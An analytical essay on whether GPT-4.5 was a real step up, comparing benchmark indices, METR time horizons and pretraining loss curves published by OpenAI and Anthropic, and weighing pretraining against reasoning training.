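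The need for new benchmarks is a poor measure of a model's progress, because it depends on how much room the old ones have left and on which other models exist. Epoch AI notes that before GPT-5 arrived, scores were already close to 100% on most tests where GPT-3 had a meaningful score, which makes the generations hard to compare directly. It also cautions against simply counting percentage points, since going from 90% to 95% is arguably harder than going from 50% to 55%. GPT-4 was ahead of every other model when it came out, so it was the one that saturated the old tests. By February 2025, o1 and o3-mini had already done this in mathematics and science. GPT-4.5 could therefore have improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.5 without creating a need for new benchmarks.

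### The Epoch Capabilities Index

What the dispute needs is a scale that survives the replacement of individual tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a method for building one, and Epoch AI uses it for its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

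score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores together.

The index can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks. If one was tested on A and B and the other on B and C, their results on B help show how hard A and C are relative to each other. Results from other models tested on several of these benchmarks tighten the estimate. The calculation uses neither compute nor release date, so the index avoids the circularity of estimating a model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI now fits it to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, with scores rescaled so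 that random guessing counts as zero. The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

These are the values that Epoch AI used in an analysis of September 2026:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | June 2023 version | 113.0 | 105.1 to 117.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
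| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 137.5 | 134.7 to 139.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

GPT-4.5 is 11 points above GPT-4, which is 13 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo. Given the width of the intervals, these two half-steps are about the same size on this scale, even though GPT-4 amazed people in 2023 and GPT-4.5 bored them in 2025. GPT-4.5 is nearly 9 points above GPT-4o, so most of its gain over GPT-4 came after GPT-4o, whereas on SWE-bench GPT-4o had already made most of the gain.

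Time horizons show a similar result. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their original scale predicts its METR time horizon fairly well, and their formula implies about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 7 for GPT-4o, 23 for GPT-4.5 and 46 for o1. METR directly measured 30 minutes for GPT-4.5, which is reasonably close. The formula implies a sixfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's horizon at 36 times GPT-3's, so a sixfold increase is half that step on a log scale.

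None of these comparisons with GPT-4 isolates pretraining. GPT-4.1, the cheaper replacement for GPT-4.5, has the same score, which suggests that improved data and post-training can do a lot. GPT-4.5 also did not stand out from the steady progress over time. The best non-reasoning models had gained about 6 points a year since GPT-4, and Epoch's trend line gives 135.6 for the day GPT-4.5 came out, two points below its actual score and well within the margin of error. Epoch included GPT-4.5 when it fitted that line, which pulls the two figures slightly closer together.

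The index also assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The simplification matters for GPT-4.5 because most of the 59 benchmarks test mathematics, code, puzzles or agentic tasks, and only a few test factual recall. o3-mini has an ECI of 141.5, four points above GPT-4.5, even though it answers 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly and GPT-4.5 answers 62.5%.

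## Pretraining loss, and the gains it does not record

Votes and benchmark scores depend on both pretraining and post-training, whereas pretraining loss depends only on pretraining because developers measure it on the base model. OpenAI never released the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, but it published their losses in November 2026. GPT-4.5's loss is lower by an amount that looks tiny, but judging whether it is tiny takes some work.

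### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

To measure loss, a developer runs the base model on text outside its training data and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 50% after "I really", and "chocolate" 4% after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.69 and 3.22, and their average, 2.30, is the loss. The perplexity is e^2.30, or 10, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced ten equally likely tokens. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

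Loss falls fairly regularly as developers add compute. The usual scaling law is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, because even an ideal predictor could not always guess the next word. The remainder, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and α by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses.

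If α is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a drop of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%. Halving it would take about a million (2^20) times the compute. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the reducible part because E does not change.

The law predicts loss, but not how large a gain will feel to a user. The same 11% improvement in loss might come from solving a new class of problems or from guessing variable names slightly more often. A model can therefore match the predicted loss exactly and still disappoint its users.

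### Why OpenAI tests on its own code

In the April 2025 video about GPT-4.5's pretraining, OpenAI's researchers said that they judged the model by its loss on the company's own code. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that training data drawn from much of the internet often includes public test questions, or close copies of them, so a better score may only reflect memorization. OpenAI's "monorepo", a single repository for the company's code, is private, and OpenAI deliberately keeps the test material out of the training data.

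Loss is very sensitive to leaks of this kind, because a memorised passage has a loss close to zero. If 3% of a test leaked into the training data and the model memorised it, the model's loss on the test would fall by about 3%, which is as large as the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's test.

Loss on private code measures only a narrow part of what a model knows. GPT-4.5's clearest gain was in knowledge of obscure facts, and an AI company's code probably contains few of them, so loss on that code could easily understate the gain.

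### GPT-4.5 on OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Pachocki wants developers to compare their losses and use them in shared safety standards, and published OpenAI's loss curve on 22 November as a first step. The curve covers 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI tested all 13 on the same held-out sample of its code.

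GPT-4.5 is on the curve. The perplexities below follow from the losses. The last column is Anthropic's capability index. Its scores for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 are within two points of Epoch AI's ECI.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
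| o3 | about 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

The first two losses are Pachocki's, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other figures come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, as summarized in Japanese in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the same numbers for GPT-4o and o1.

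GPT-4.5's loss is therefore about 0.028 below GPT-4o's and 0.034 below GPT-4's, though rounding in the GPT-4 figure means the second gap could be anywhere from 0.029 to 0.039. GPT-4o typically gave the correct next token a probability of 40.5%, and GPT-4.5 gave it 41.6%. That difference is too small to notice in a single word, but over 1,000 tokens of code it adds up to 28 units of log-probability, so GPT-4.5 would typically give the correct passage a probability more than a trillion times as high as GPT-4o would. These figures don't measure how useful the difference is.

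Loss fell by about 0.08 in the previous half-generation, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That is more than twice the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, although the two steps are about the same size on the ECI. Better post-training may have made up the difference in GPT-4.5's benchmark scores. A given reduction in loss may also raise benchmark scores more when the loss is already low, or GPT-4 may have had a larger increase in compute over GPT-3.5 than GPT-4.5 had over GPT-4. The losses alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

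These losses also don't show whether GPT-4.5 was on trend for its compute. Raschka would have liked the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI gave only dates. A rough check is possible using later OpenAI models, which have reached a loss of about 0.76. The irreducible loss E can't be higher than that, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's 0.91 loss was reducible, and at most all of it was. With α = 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute should then have lowered the loss by between 0.016 and 0.099. The actual fall of 0.034 is within this range, and would be exactly on trend if E were about 0.60. This is a weak test, because a fall half or twice as large would also have been within the range.

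There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz, in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces leaves more to guess in each, which raises the loss per token even if the model is no worse. Without a correction, the figures would understate the improvement over GPT-4, but probably not the improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI also admits that the test sample is small, but every model is tested on the same sample, so some of the sampling error should cancel in comparisons between them.

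Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. These links between loss and capability are of limited use for judging GPT-4.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI also changed its post-training a great deal between GPT-4 and the models that did the mathematics, so their low loss may have been necessary for the results but not sufficient.

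### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The two companies' figures are not comparable, because each measured loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict than dense, unusual code, so a lower loss may only mean that a company's code is more repetitive. According to oaoage, only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. The slopes can also mislead, since loss on very predictable code has less room to fall.

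Kaplan's main criticism is that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models illustrate this best. GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. o3 scores another 6.5 points higher, again with hardly any change in loss. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic found the same with its Claude Sonnet models. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

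Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity. This is expected, because developers measure loss by giving a model the true text and checking its prediction of what comes next. During this test, the model cannot write out a chain of thought, notice a mistake and correct it.

Kaplan also objects that a lab could shift its loss figure by changing how it arranges training or formats the test, and that a limit on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Neither objection casts much doubt on GPT-4.5's figure, because OpenAI trained the model long before anyone proposed such a limit and had little reason to make the loss look higher or lower than it was.

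The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 is a single case, and it includes the invention of reasoning training, a one-time event. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studies how quickly models ordinarily improve at constant loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models whose developers had published both the finished weights and the base model. They were released from January 2025 to July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from its loss and release date.

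The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in ECI. With loss held constant, models gained 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models gained 13.3. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress in these models came without any improvement in next-token prediction. At 6.9 points a year, developers would match GPT-4.5's 9-point lead over GPT-4o in about 15 months without lowering the loss.

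Ivanov doubts that the 52% figure applies to closed models like OpenAI's. The sample is also small and omits DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the available hardware, and the estimate shifts more when Ivanov uses only one company's models. The more important limit for judging GPT-4.5 is that every model in the sample already had reasoning training, so the figure excludes the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which was OpenAI's alternative in 2024.

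Toby Ord had objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a code test would exaggerate their progress. In the same work, Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three agreed closely and gave much the same main result, which is some reassurance about testing on code. But agreement across models that differ a hundredfold in size doesn't guarantee agreement over a gap as small as 0.028. GPT-4.5's advantage on ordinary prose could still be larger than its advantage on code.

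### Why reasoning was the better purchase

By these figures, GPT-4.5 could follow the scaling trend and still be a poor purchase. Customers paid 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's price for a model that scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. OpenAI had already gained 15.5 points with o1, using a base model whose loss was no better than GPT-4o's. A scaling law can accurately predict the return on pretraining compute even when another method offers a better return.

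Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the saving varies by benchmark. To illustrate, it supposes that OpenAI spent about $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the pretraining would have cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training another $4 million. Epoch thinks that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training would have been at least as useful. It estimates that $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training could have matched GPT-4.5.

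Epoch's estimate implies that reasoning training can replace a tenfold increase in pretraining, which is the nominal step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. On average, reasoning training therefore cancelled the advantage GPT-4.5 gained from additional pretraining, but o1 still recalled fewer facts than GPT-4.5.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's chief research officer until late 2024, reached a similar view when GPT-4.5 came out. He took o1's lead on most problems as a sign that pretraining was not the best use of compute in 2025, but he expected it to become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

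OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and expensive, because the model has to produce long answers to many practice problems. Epoch adds that OpenAI would have needed many experiments and much more high-quality training material to do it well. The company was short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and some people had expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023. Epoch suspects that GPT-4.5 was itself an attempt at GPT-5.

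OpenAI therefore put the post-training into a smaller model, which became GPT-5. This is Epoch's reconstruction, not OpenAI's account, but the loss curve is consistent with it. As Mowshowitz reads the chart, even GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was little better at predicting text. OpenAI's progress between the two was almost all in post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

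Epoch did not expect this to last. It cited one estimate that developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Once that compute is as large as the pretraining budget, tripling it becomes expensive. In September 2025, Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Pretraining since GPT-4.5

OpenAI's pretraining did begin to improve again, and much faster than before. Cotra and Denain find that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, which equals 15 months of progress at the earlier rate and a little over two months at the later one. Only a few of the 13 models are recent enough to determine the new slope, so the sevenfold acceleration is approximate, but loss is clearly falling faster. On Mowshowitz's reading, the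 improvement started with GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 has a far lower loss than either.

The people who concluded from GPT-4.5 that pretraining had stopped working were wrong. It is less clear whether the people who wanted bigger runs were right, because OpenAI has not published the compute behind its 2026 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" but gives no figure for any of them.

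Size alone almost certainly can't explain the fall from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to the 0.76 of the model that began producing major mathematical results. That drop of 0.116 is 3.4 times the drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If ten times the compute produced the earlier drop, repeating it 3.4 times would take more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, and under the scaling law each further step takes more compute than the last. No company had enough chips for that. Most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data, perhaps including the larger share of code that worries Ord. This fits Pachocki's post, in which he describes an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" and says that a similar one could come as soon as 2027.

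OpenAI's researchers had said that GPT-4.5's training run was short of data in some respects. The later models suggest that pretraining could still produce large gains that GPT-4.5 did not get from its extra compute.
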